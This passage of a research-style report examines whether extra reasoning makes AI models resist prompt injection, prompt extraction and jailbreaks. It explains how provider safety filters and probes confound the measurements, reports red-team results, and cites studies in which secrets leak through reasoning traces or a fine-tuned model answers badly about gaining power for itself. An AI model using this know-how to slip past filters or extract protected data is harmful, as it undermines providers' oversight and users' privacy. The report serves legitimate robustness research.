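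None of the 37 changes occurred on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise about snapshots, but the researchers set a high threshold for reporting a change, so they could have missed small ones. Also, the OpenAI models they name as returning log probabilities, such as the GPT-4.1 series, are not reasoning models.

### Which tests work on closed reasoning models

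Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service offering models from many providers, returned log probabilities. Those endpoints included all the available xAI models, and the researchers detected a change in one of them, the closed reasoning model Grok 4. For most closed reasoning models, an outsider needs a test that can detect changes from text alone.

In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts that leave a model almost evenly split between two first tokens. At the lowest temperature, a model normally outputs the same first token every time, but on these prompts it alternates, perhaps between "The" and "A". Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that the model always outputs the same one. The method scored 0.9 on the same scale and cost $2.20 a year.

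The test requires the first token the model generates, which for a reasoning model is the start of its hidden reasoning trace. It failed on two gpt-oss models because Amazon's service did not return their reasoning. A customer can avoid this problem by switching reasoning off on models that allow it.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a model's final answers. The test repeatedly asks the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models favour some options even when choosing "at random", so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. One check asks five questions 50 times each and compares the results with a stored set of 1,000 answers per question.

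The method worked on closed models including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with reasoning switched off or at the lowest available effort. Across four models, a check cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5% of the time. However, Miao and colleagues designed the method to catch resellers who substitute one model for another, so these figures apply to detecting a completely different model. A small safety update might leave the fingerprint unchanged. The method also raised false alarms on GPT-6-Sol, often reporting a difference after some minor changes to the settings, including neutral system prompts and shorter output limits.

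Testing at the lowest effort could also miss changes to how much a model reasons at high effort, because a provider could make them without affecting which colour the model picks at low effort. These may be the most important changes to detect in a study of reasoning and robustness.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares each answer from a service with many answers from a trusted copy of the same model run locally. This test uses ordinary prompts, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise it, but it requires the model's weights. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features such as word choice and emotional tone across large samples of text. The paper tests older OpenAI models and Llama 3, so the method's accuracy on current reasoning models is unknown.

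| Test | What it needs | Use on closed reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | Only where the service returns them |
| Evenly split prompts | The first token generated | Only with reasoning visible or switched off |
| Repeated simple choices | Stored answers from the original model | Yes, at the lowest effort |
| Features of the writing | Large text samples from both dates | Possible in principle |
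| Comparison with a trusted copy | The model's weights | No |

### Control prompts

Detecting a change in a model does not show whether it has become easier or harder to attack. Moving the model to new hardware might set off a log-probability alarm without affecting the attack success rate. A new filter against prompt injection might halve the success rate without setting off the alarm, because the test prompt, the letter "x", would pass through the filter.

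A researcher comparing effort settings can partly avoid the problem by sending low-effort and high-effort requests in random order over the same period, so that an update halfway through affects both settings about equally. This takes no extra requests, but it cannot help someone trying to match a figure published a year earlier.

For that, researchers need a fixed set of control prompts that measure the behaviour they care about, such as refusing harmful requests. They run the set during the original study and publish the results with the date and settings. Anyone planning a rerun sends the same prompts first. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the share of prompts whose outcome differs between two versions:

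D = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a prompt from the set, and *g*ₜ(*x*) is the type of outcome version *t* produces for it, such as an answer or a refusal. The measure counts both a vague answer and detailed harmful instructions as answers, so someone also has to grade the answers to detect changes in content.

D will usually be above zero even if the model hasn't changed. A model that refuses a certain request 90% of the time will give different outcomes on two runs 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Kaplan therefore uses a null test, running the same model twice to measure how much the results differ by chance, and counts only a larger difference as evidence of a change.

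With 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, Kaplan's test could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points in the refusal rate. Detecting a change of five points would take roughly 170 to 760 requests.

Researchers should also run the control prompts at every effort setting in the study. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight reasoning model, on medical advice, 75% of it subtly harmful, then asked it questions about gaining resources or influence for itself. With reasoning off, it gave acceptable answers 30.4 percentage points less often than a version trained entirely on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was 1.2 points, well within the noise. An update like this would make reasoning look about 29 points more protective than before, and a control set run only with reasoning on would not detect the change. Kaplan caused the change deliberately in a small model,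 so ordinary updates may have much milder effects.

Control prompts have several weaknesses. If researchers publish them, a developer may train a model to refuse those exact requests. A closed grader may also change. A fixed set of prompts cannot show how a model would hold up against an attacker who adapts. Researchers also have to record the baseline while the original model is still available, which only OpenAI could still do for o1-preview and o1-mini.

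## Safety filters around the model: Anthropic and OpenAI

A provider can make attacks fail more often without changing the model. Anthropic offers one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), only their safeguards differ. Fable 5.1 is open to anyone and has extra filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. The same attacks could therefore succeed at very different rates on the two services. If attacks succeed less often at high reasoning effort, the filters could be the cause instead of the reasoning.

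### Where the filters act

Anthropic's filters are mostly classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one that reads the user's request and another that reads the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design, in which one classifier reads the request and the answer together, and probes read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Fable 5 has a similar system for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation.

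OpenAI also puts classifiers around its models, and its *Path to Astra* describes additional monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity by the model itself. Some of the company's checks apply to whole accounts. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, returns errors to organisations that repeatedly send high-risk ones, and may eventually cut off their access.

How much the filters affect a test depends heavily on its subject. On Fable models, they cover offensive cybersecurity, much of biology, some work on building AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. OpenAI's account checks mainly concern biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In a test of how well models exploit software flaws, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. But the filters made no measurable difference on single harmful requests across 16 policy areas. Fable 5 gave harmless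 responses 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5, without the filters, did so 97.09% of the time, with overlapping margins of error.

Filters can also react to text the user did not write. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web results. In a prompt injection test, the planted instruction could therefore trigger a block before the model can resist it.

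Users usually learn that a filter has acted, but the amount of detail varies:

| Service | What the filter does | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, Fable models | Sends most blocked requests to an Opus model | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered |
| Claude API | Stops the request, unless the developer has set up a fallback model | A refusal marker, usually with a category, and the name of any fallback model that answered |
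| OpenAI API, cybersecurity | Stops a request or suspends access | An error with the code "cyber_policy" |
| ChatGPT and Codex | Delays the answer for another check, and may withhold it | A message that a check is running or that the content can't be shown |

Anthropic briefly made an exception with Fable 5. The system card published with the model on 9 June 2026, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described measures that made the model less effective at certain AI-development work without telling the user. By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced them with a visible switch to an Opus model. Few robustness tests would have involved that kind of work, but in those that did, the tester would have seen only a poor answer, and a grader might well have counted it as resistance.

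### Two explanations for the same fall

Let M be the share of attempts on which the model itself would comply, and d the share of those that the filter stops. The attack success rate an outsider observes is then

S = M(1 − d)

Suppose a researcher sends 1,000 attacks at low effort and 1,000 at high effort, and the success rate falls from 2% to 1%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Low effort | High effort: the model resists more | High effort: the filter stops more |
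|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| d | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Attempts the model would comply with | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Of those, stopped by the filter | 180 | 90 | 190 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| S | 2% | 1% | 1% |

If successful attacks fall from 20 to 10, reasoning may have halved how often the model complies, much as OpenAI's January 2025 paper would predict, or the filter may be stopping more attacks while the model is exactly as easy to attack as before. The researcher sees the same fall in both cases, so the fall alone is no evidence that reasoning made the model more robust.

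The filter's share could change if a provider updates the filter between the two batches or puts the account under stricter checks after the first. Random ordering accounts for both, but it would not help if effort itself affects the filter. For example, longer reasoning gives a probe or a monitor more to examine, so the filter might catch more attacks at high effort. The customer would then be safer at high effort, but only on a service with the filter.

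Filters also greatly increase the number of attempts a test needs. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the effort settings, distinguishing 20% from 10% takes about 200 attempts per setting, and distinguishing 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. If a filter stopped 99% of the attacks that would otherwise work, rates of 20% and 10% would fall to 0.2% and 0.1%, and the researcher would need about 23,500 attempts per setting. The researcher would then know that S had fallen, but not whether M or d was the cause.

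### Anthropic's tests with and without safeguards

Developers can keep filters from affecting their results by switching off their own safeguards. In the June 2026 system card, Anthropic reports prompt injection tests on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with safeguards on and off, and with thinking on and off. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates don't describe the latest models, but they show how filters can affect a comparison.

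Anthropic ran the coding and computer-use tests with Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. For the browser test, professional red-teamers supplied the attacks. Anthropic tested each model in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each, and counted only the attacks that the model viewed.

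| Model and task | No safeguards, thinking off | No safeguards, thinking on | Safeguards, thinking off | Safeguards, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% | 7.03% | 4.11% | 2.09% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 6.21% | 7.14% | 3.75% | 5.11% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6, coding | 45.26% | 12.71% | 8.70% | 2.99% |
| Sonnet 4.6, computer use | 14.4% | 12.0% | 6.32% | 6.21% |
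| Sonnet 4.6, browser | 47.3% | 50.7% | 10.9% | 24.7% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate against both models in the coding test. For Opus 4.8, it cut the rate by a factor of about 2.5 without safeguards and about 2 with them. An outsider who could test only the model with safeguards would have correctly found that thinking helps, but would have somewhat underestimated how much.

The same outsider would have wrongly concluded that thinking makes Sonnet 4.6 much more vulnerable in the browser. With safeguards on, attacks succeeded more than twice as often when the model was thinking, and they worked at least once in 60 of the 129 environments, compared with 39 when it was not. With safeguards off, the two success rates were close, at 50.7% and 47.3%. Nearly all of the difference came from the safeguards, which stopped about 77% of otherwise successful attacks when thinking was off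 and about 51% when it was on.

An outsider could make the opposite error with Opus 4.8 in the browser. On the unprotected model, the attack success rate was 17.8% without thinking and 31.5% with it. The safeguards brought both rates close to zero, and an updated set brought both to 0.08%, so an outsider would hardly have noticed the difference. Anthropic does not explain this difference, but some of it could be because the red-teamers developed their attacks mainly on models that were thinking, if they did so.

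In all six rows, the safeguards stopped a smaller share of the otherwise successful attacks when thinking was on. The differences are small in some rows and the scenarios overlap, so this may not be a general pattern. A thinking model may stop the crudest attacks that the filter would also have caught, leaving the filter with harder ones. That would fit the coding results, but not the browser results, where more attacks got past the model when thinking was on. Whatever the cause, a tester can't safely assume that d stays fixed when the amount of reasoning changes.

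These tests compare thinking on with thinking off, so they do not show what happens between low and high effort. The attacker also had an advantage against Sonnet 4.6 in coding, because that was one of the models it had trained on.

### What error codes can reveal

Outsiders could work out M if a filter blocked only harmful answers and marked every block. Each marked block would then be an attempt on which the model had complied, so M would equal the successes plus the blocks. In the earlier example, the researcher would see these results:

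| Per 1,000 attempts | Low effort | High effort: the model resists more | High effort: the filter stops more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Marked blocks | 180 | 90 | 190 |
| Refusals by the model | 800 | 900 | 800 |

The two explanations are now easy to tell apart. The researcher would also be comparing 20% with 10% again, so 200 attempts per setting would be enough.

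Anthropic's API gives testers some help in telling a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, but its documentation is inconsistent. *Handle streaming refusals* says that a classifier's block carries a refusal marker in the stop reason field, while the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. The *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that both appear in the stop reason field. A tester should first send a few requests that the model is sure to refuse and see how the API reports them.

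The calculation doesn't work when a filter acts before the model has answered, because nobody knows what the model would have done. If a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 requests and 20 of the other 100 succeed, M could be anywhere from 2% to 92%. Counting successes only among the unblocked requests gives 20%, but this is a fair estimate of M only if the filter is equally likely to block requests the model would refuse and requests it would comply with. A good filter mostly blocks requests the model would comply with, so the estimate will tend to be too low.

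Blocks that arrive partway through an answer are more informative, because a researcher could grade the partial text to see whether the model had begun to comply. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard that text, which is sensible for a product.

OpenAI's error code can be harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the code "cyber_policy" can mean that OpenAI has temporarily revoked access because of suspicious activity in the customer's traffic, so the request that receives the error may be harmless. OpenAI also uses the code when it blocks individual requests from organisations with zero data retention, whose data it does not keep. A researcher can't tell from the code alone which of these has happened.

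Anthropic returns a blocked request as a successful response, often with no content, and lists it as "succeeded" in a batch job. A script that checks only for errors would therefore miss every block, and a grader would record an empty answer as a failed attack.

A fallback model causes a different error, because the researcher gets an answer from a model they did not mean to test. After a switch, Anthropic sends later requests in that conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Anthropic identifies conversations by their content, so repeated runs of the same multi-turn attack might also go to that model. The response names the model that answered, and testers can avoid the problem by leaving fallback off.

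### Refusal wording and response times

When there is no code, the wording of a refusal can suggest whether it came from a filter or the model. A filter tends to produce a stock message, such as "This content can't be shown" in Codex, while a model usually refers to the request. But a model can also give a short, generic refusal, and providers change their messages. Anthropic warns that the wording of the explanation attached to a block may change. Token counts are better evidence, because a response blocked before any output has zero output tokens, while a refusal written by the model has some.

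Response times are even weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that an extra check can slow a response, but high effort and busy servers also slow responses. Researchers could look for runs that took unusually long for their token count, compared with other runs at the same setting. Such a delay would suggest that a check had run, but it would not show that the check had changed the outcome, because OpenAI releases the answer if it passes.

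### Account restrictions

A test with 2,300 attempts at each of two settings requires 4,600 attacks, the kind of traffic that providers look for. OpenAI warns an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests and, if the requests continue, usually ends its access to GPT-5 after seven days. A university team could lose access before finishing the experiment. In cybersecurity cases, OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that has not given each user a separate identifier, which would also interrupt colleagues' unrelated work.

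If a provider suspects an account of misuse, its extra safety checks can change test results before it blocks the account. OpenAI said in June 2026 that an account with many risky requests might face extra checks on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, even on other subjects. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did not have these checks. This difference may complicate the prompt injection study described earlier, in which attacks succeeded far more often on Luna than on Terra. It probably had little effect there, since a planted shopping instruction looks nothing like a request for biological or cybersecurity help.

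According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model itself to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An account's history can therefore alter M as well as d, and a second team with a clean account might get different rates even if both teams randomise the order of their requests.

OpenAI has warned that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt harmless tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An agent interrupted during a prompt injection test completes neither the planted instruction nor the user's task. Testers should report how often the agent finished the user's task, so that readers can tell resistance to the injection from an interruption.

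### Programmes for approved researchers

Both companies relax some restrictions for approved users. OpenAI has Trusted Access for Cyber and a special access programme for the life sciences. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program. An approved security researcher could get closer to measuring M on cybersecurity requests. The programmes are for defensive security and scientific work, so they offer little to researchers testing refusals about extremism or self-harm.

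Approval also makes a rerun harder. OpenAI limits approval to a particular organisation, project, model and product. It also says that a model's alias may resolve differently depending on the customer's access, so two teams could send identical requests under the same model name and reach different models. A published result should therefore state the type of access as well as the model name.

Some outsiders test by invitation. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the institute's testers found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a public competition against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. It drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two successful jailbreaks, each for a single task. Participants had no API access, so they could not run the large automated comparisons needed to test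 reasoning. Even with API access, comparing success rates would be impractical with so few successes. If the success rate were two in 100,000, detecting a halving would take more than two million attempts per setting.

### When the filtered service is the right thing to test

Developers can reasonably reply that users and attackers encounter the filtered service. A weakness in the bare model does little harm if the filters block every attack that exploits it. On this view, the most useful figure for Opus 4.8 in the browser is the 0.5% with safeguards, not the 31.5% without. Filters can greatly improve protection. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of a set of cyber tasks on Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards, but only 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic also accepts that its filters block some harmless work, which its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies on the grounds that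 misuse could be catastrophic.

This argument settles claims about how well a particular product resists attack at a particular time. Results for one product may not apply to another, since OpenAI uses different cyber safeguards in its API and in Codex. Results also go out of date. Anthropic calls its results for Fable 5 a snapshot because it updates its filters on a different schedule from its models.

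The argument does not apply to OpenAI's claim that more reasoning makes a model harder to attack, because that claim is about M. OpenAI tests the model alone for this purpose. It ran the jailbreak tests in the Astra system card without its production safeguards and says they measure only one layer of protection. An outsider who repeated those tests through the API would be comparing S with OpenAI's figure for M. A lower attack success rate would not confirm OpenAI's figure, because the filters might have caused the difference. A clearly higher rate, with the same attacks and grader and no fallback model, would count against the figure, since a filter that only blocks can't make attacks succeed more often.

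## Budget forcing on twelve open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without a provider's filter, read the whole reasoning trace and decide how long the trace will be. Six months after OpenAI published its claim, Wu, Xiang and colleagues used this freedom to test it on twelve open-weight reasoning models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025). Their study is a replication because it used different models and materials from OpenAI's. Their results for final answers largely agree with OpenAI's. Longer reasoning helped models resist two kinds of attack and made no clear difference to a third. But when the researchers graded the reasoning traces instead, the models did worse with longer reasoning.

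### How budget forcing works

Wu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's paper gives little detail about how it increased reasoning, so they used a published technique called budget forcing. It comes from Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues' *s1* (2025), where it raised a model's score on competition maths from 50% to 57%. A reasoning model ends its trace with a special marker and then starts its answer. Someone running the model can add or remove that marker:

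1. Choose a budget, such as 1,000 tokens.
2. Let the model reason, and count the tokens.
3. If the model tries to end its trace before reaching the budget, leave out the end marker, add the word "Wait," and let it continue.
4. When the trace reaches the budget, add the end marker and the words "Final Answer:".
5. Let the model write its answer, with the trace as part of its input.

Wu and colleagues used budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens, so their charts have units, unlike OpenAI's. A fixed budget also stops an attack from changing how long the model reasons. In OpenAI's experiments, the "Think Less" and "nerd sniping" attacks did change it.

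The models have 8 to 32 billion parameters according to the paper's appendix, but the main text gives the lower end as 7 billion. Two are Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models. The other ten are Alibaba's Qwen models or other developers' models built on them, so the study provides far fewer than twelve independent tests.

### Three public test sets

| Task | Items | Example | The model resists if |
|---|---|---|---|
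| Prompt injection | 500 from SEP | A passage about a financial law ends by asking what books are made of | It ignores the planted question |
| Prompt extraction | 570 from TensorTrust | A user asks a "bank security robot" to turn its instructions into Python code | It does not reveal the exact passcode |
| Harmful requests | 450 from SORRY-Bench | A user asks for help making malware | It refuses, according to GPT-4o-mini |

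In prompt extraction, which OpenAI's paper did not cover, the attacker tries to make a model reveal confidential text from its system prompt. A simple program can search the output for a passcode, though it would miss one the model spelled backwards. SEP supplies the answer to each planted question ("paper", in the example), so those responses are also easy to check. Only the harmful-request scores depend on a closed grader.

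The researchers added explicit rules to the first two tasks, telling the models to ignore any instructions in the data and never to reveal passwords. They added no rules for harmful requests, reasoning that the models should already refuse them.

### Results on final answers

Wu and colleagues report robustness, the share of attacks a model resists, which is 100% minus the attack success rate.

| Model and task | Robustness at 100 tokens | Robustness at 16,000 tokens |
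|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, prompt injection | About 35% | About 75% |
| QwQ-32B, prompt extraction | About 60% | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful requests | About 70% | About 70% |

With about 500 items per task, sampling error in each comparison is roughly 5 or 6 percentage points either way, so QwQ-32B's gains are real. Most of the other models also improved on the first two tasks. Qwen3-8B's flat result could hide a change of a few points.

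These effects are much clearer than those in the outside tests of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.6-Terra, partly because the range of reasoning is much wider. QwQ-32B's attack success rate on prompt injection fell from 65% to 25% as reasoning tokens increased 160-fold. If every doubling of tokens cut the rate by the same proportion, a fivefold increase would cut it by about a quarter. A reduction of that size is well within the margin of error of the GPT-5-mini test and at the very edge of it for Terra. Reasoning might therefore protect the closed models about as much as it protected QwQ-32B, and the tests of low and high effort could have missed the effect.

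The evidence on keeping secrets is less consistent. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) told models to reveal information only to users who gave a password. Switching reasoning on tended to make the models worse at withholding it from everyone else. However, the researchers limited reasoning models to 400 new tokens and compared reasoning with no reasoning, so they did not test the long traces with which QwQ-32B did best.

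### Why harmful requests may be different

OpenAI also found that reasoning helped most where the rule was clear. Wu and colleagues say their flat result on harmful requests agrees with this, and suggest that such requests are often too ambiguous for more thinking to settle what to do. But the two results are less alike than they seem, because Wu and colleagues sent plain requests without jailbreaks, while OpenAI's flat results came from rewritten requests and an automated attacker. OpenAI found that extra compute did help against published jailbreaks.

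The added instructions could also explain the difference between tasks. Wu and colleagues credit explicit instructions for much of the gain on prompt injection, and the harmful requests came with none. Rerunning the harmful requests with explicit instructions would show whether the instructions or the subject has more effect.

Another possibility is that models decide whether to refuse before they have done much reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four open-weight models, including Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning from the group of twelve. The study cut traces short at several points and sampled eight final answers from each shortened trace. After the first 20% of a trace, the eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse. Forcing a model to reason beyond its natural stopping point did not change this pattern. The model's internal state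 at the first reasoning token also predicted the outcome, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. If the decision comes this early, raising the reasoning budget from 100 tokens to 16,000 would make little difference.

Reasoning may help more when a model has to work out that a request is harmful. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split harmful requests into fragments and scattered them through up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated text. In the longest texts, gpt-oss-120b avoided fulfilling the request in 12% of its responses at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. It avoided fulfilling 98% of requests that appeared whole in texts of that length.

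### What the study does not reproduce

| | OpenAI, January 2025 | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | o1-preview and o1-mini | Twelve open-weight models |
| Safety training | OpenAI's own, based on its internal policies | Varies by developer; two models had extra safety fine-tuning |
| Extra reasoning | Requested from the model | Forced to a fixed length |
| Attacks | Fixed, automated and human | Fixed |
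| Tasks | Arithmetic, web pages, internal rules, misuse prompts, images | SEP, TensorTrust, SORRY-Bench |

The lack of adaptive attacks is probably the most important gap. SEP's planted questions are short, harmless and unrelated to the main task, and nobody revised them when a model ignored one. A model that learns to ignore a question about books may still follow an instruction written to look like part of the main task.

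With so many differences, the study can support OpenAI's general claim but cannot be used to check any of its figures. The positive result still makes it less likely that the benefit depends on something specific to OpenAI's models or training.

Wu and colleagues also measured only whether the models ignored the planted question, not whether they did their main task, so a model that wrote nonsense would get a perfect score for resisting prompt injection.

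### Forced length and trained effort

A trained effort setting can affect a trace from its first token, so a model on low effort may write a short argument and finish it. Budget forcing at 100 tokens instead interrupts a model reasoning at its usual length, perhaps while it is still restating the task. The interruption may make the model unusually easy to attack, which would exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget.

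Suppose a model naturally reasons for 600 tokens, and its robustness is 35% at 100 tokens, 73% at 600 and 75% at 16,000. Robustness rises by 40 points, but 38 of those come from letting the model finish. A customer who paid for 16,000 tokens would gain only two points over the model's normal behaviour. Researchers could show this by marking each model's natural trace length on the chart.

A different Wu, Guojun Wu (2025), found evidence of this pattern in mathematics. *It's Not That Simple: An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* tested the two halves of budget forcing separately on 30 competition problems. Cutting reasoning short lowered accuracy in all four models where the method worked. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects, and some models switched back and forth between right and wrong answers. DeepSeek's R1-Qwen-32B, also one of the twelve models in the robustness study, scored 77.8%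 whether it received no "Wait", one or two. It kept the same answer after the first "Wait" 98.9% of the time.

Forced continuation does seem to change behaviour when models handle private data. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) gave three open-weight models a user's profile and asked whether they would share particular details in a given situation. As the budget grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that leaked nothing inappropriate rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, and it kept rising past 350 tokens, the average length of the models' natural traces. But two of the models also shared fewer of the details they should have shared, by 7.8 and 3.5 points, so some of the improvement came from general caution. The wording may have contributed, since phrases such as "But, wait" prompt a model to doubt what it has just decided.

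Longer reasoning can also make a model less safe, as Zhao and colleagues found in a pilot study of s1-32B. Their later analysis of open models suggests that long stretches of harmless reasoning draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of a prompt and weaken the internal signal that leads to refusal. The content of the reasoning may matter as much as its length.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating different ways of adding computation as interchangeable just because they share a token budget. It mainly contrasts extending one trace with sampling or searching over several, but the warning also applies to forced and trained reasoning. Directly comparing the two would require an open-weight model with a trained effort setting, such as gpt-oss. A researcher could measure how many tokens the model uses at each effort setting, force a second set of runs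 to the same lengths, and compare the attack success rates.

Larger models do not necessarily make better use of long traces. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) tests how models handle conflicting instructions. On its coding tasks, the median trace was about 7,000 tokens for Qwen 3.5-397B and about 1,000 for GPT-5.4, which scored highest. Large Qwen models and Kimi K2.5 repeatedly rechecked each instruction without changing the final answer. Neither this study nor Fu and colleagues' repeats the sweep from 100 to 16,000 tokens, so it is still uncertain whether a much larger open-weight model would show the same curve.

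### When the trace itself counts

OpenAI assumed in its experiments that attackers see only the final answer. Wu and colleagues dropped this assumption and checked the reasoning traces for unwanted text, regardless of the final answer. On prompt injection, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. On prompt extraction, it fell by roughly 60%. On harmful requests, the decline was smaller, at 20% to 40% across the models. The researchers call this an inverse scaling law.

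Extra reasoning can add a passcode to a trace but never remove one, because the first 100 tokens are still there when the trace reaches 16,000. The direction of the result was therefore inevitable for a test that searches for a particular word, and the experiments show how large the effect is. The decline on harmful requests was less predictable, because a grader might judge a trace differently once it ends in a refusal.

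Wu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. Suppose every token has at least a probability *p* of being unwanted, whatever came before it. The chance that one token is harmless is then at most 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *L* tokens are harmless is at most (1 − *p*)ᴸ. The chance of at least one unwanted token is therefore at least

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ

This is the formula for repeated attacks again, with tokens in place of attempts. It does not require the tokens to be independent, because *p* is a minimum that holds after any earlier text. For *p* = 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, it gives:

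| Length of trace | Minimum chance of unwanted text |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 10% |
| 4,000 tokens | 33% |
| 16,000 tokens | 80% |

The result depends entirely on *p*. Language models generally give every token some probability, so a minimum above zero is plausible, but it could be tiny. If *p* were one in a trillion, the guaranteed risk at 16,000 tokens would be about one in 60 million. Some common sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, which makes the minimum exactly zero. In both cases the formula would still be correct, but it would not predict any noticeable danger from long traces.

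R1-Qwen-14B's results do not fit a constant risk either. By 100 tokens, about 10% of its prompt-injection traces contained unwanted text. A constant risk of about 0.001 per token would produce that figure but leave practically no clean traces at 16,000 tokens, when somewhat under 20% were still clean. A constant risk of 0.0001 roughly fits the figure at 16,000 tokens but predicts unwanted text in only 1% of traces by 100. The risk is probably highest when the model first deals with the planted question, and it must also vary between prompts. The conference abstract of *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* calls the inverse law "theoretically motivated", but the earlier version's "intuitively motivated" is a better description.

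### Whether text in a trace does harm

Unwanted text in a trace usually does little harm in a prompt injection attack, because the attacker wants to change the model's answer or actions. A simple word search would also penalise a trace in which the model mentions "paper" only while deciding to ignore the planted question, as with "pineapple" in the soup example. The falling scores on SEP may therefore partly reflect models noticing the planted question more often.

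The danger is greater if a model can use tools while it reasons, because refusing later does not undo an email it has already sent. Wu and colleagues simulated this with 750 examples, telling models they could write tool calls inside their reasoning. Phi-4-Reasoning's robustness fell from 100% at 100 tokens to about 87% at 8,000. The tools were not real, and a model with only 100 tokens had little room to call one, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents.

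In prompt extraction, a passcode in a visible trace is as useful to an attacker as one in the answer. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) found the same problem in newer open-weight models that were instructed to protect invented personal records. Across the four model families with a thinking mode, 3% to 49% of complete replies revealed protected data only in the reasoning. Thinking reduced Qwen3 8B's leaks in answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked data in either the answer or the trace. Gemma 4 31B exposed records in only 3% of replies. For Apertus 8B, a Swiss model, thinking increased leaks in answers from 69% to 79%.

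Hiding the trace reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants extracted reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Hidden text can also resurface if a service passes earlier reasoning back to the model. When Otroshi Shahreza deleted a protected record but kept the reasoning that mentioned it, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 follow-up replies.

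For harmful requests, the harm a trace can do depends on how detailed it is. When a model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous substance, its trace gives an attacker almost nothing if it only names the substance, but may give away everything the attacker wanted if it works through the production steps first. A single score for "unsafe" traces does not distinguish these cases, so someone would need to read the traces to know how much of the 20% to 40% decline matters.

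### Gradient and image attacks

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* tests stronger attacks on six open-weight models that process both images and text. It hypothesises that extra compute helps more when the attacked material resembles the model's training data. A model that cannot recognise an altered picture has no reliable information to reason from. In one example, a model without adversarial training described an altered picture of a bird as a person swimming. When the researchers gave such descriptions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify, more thinking did not improve its accuracy.

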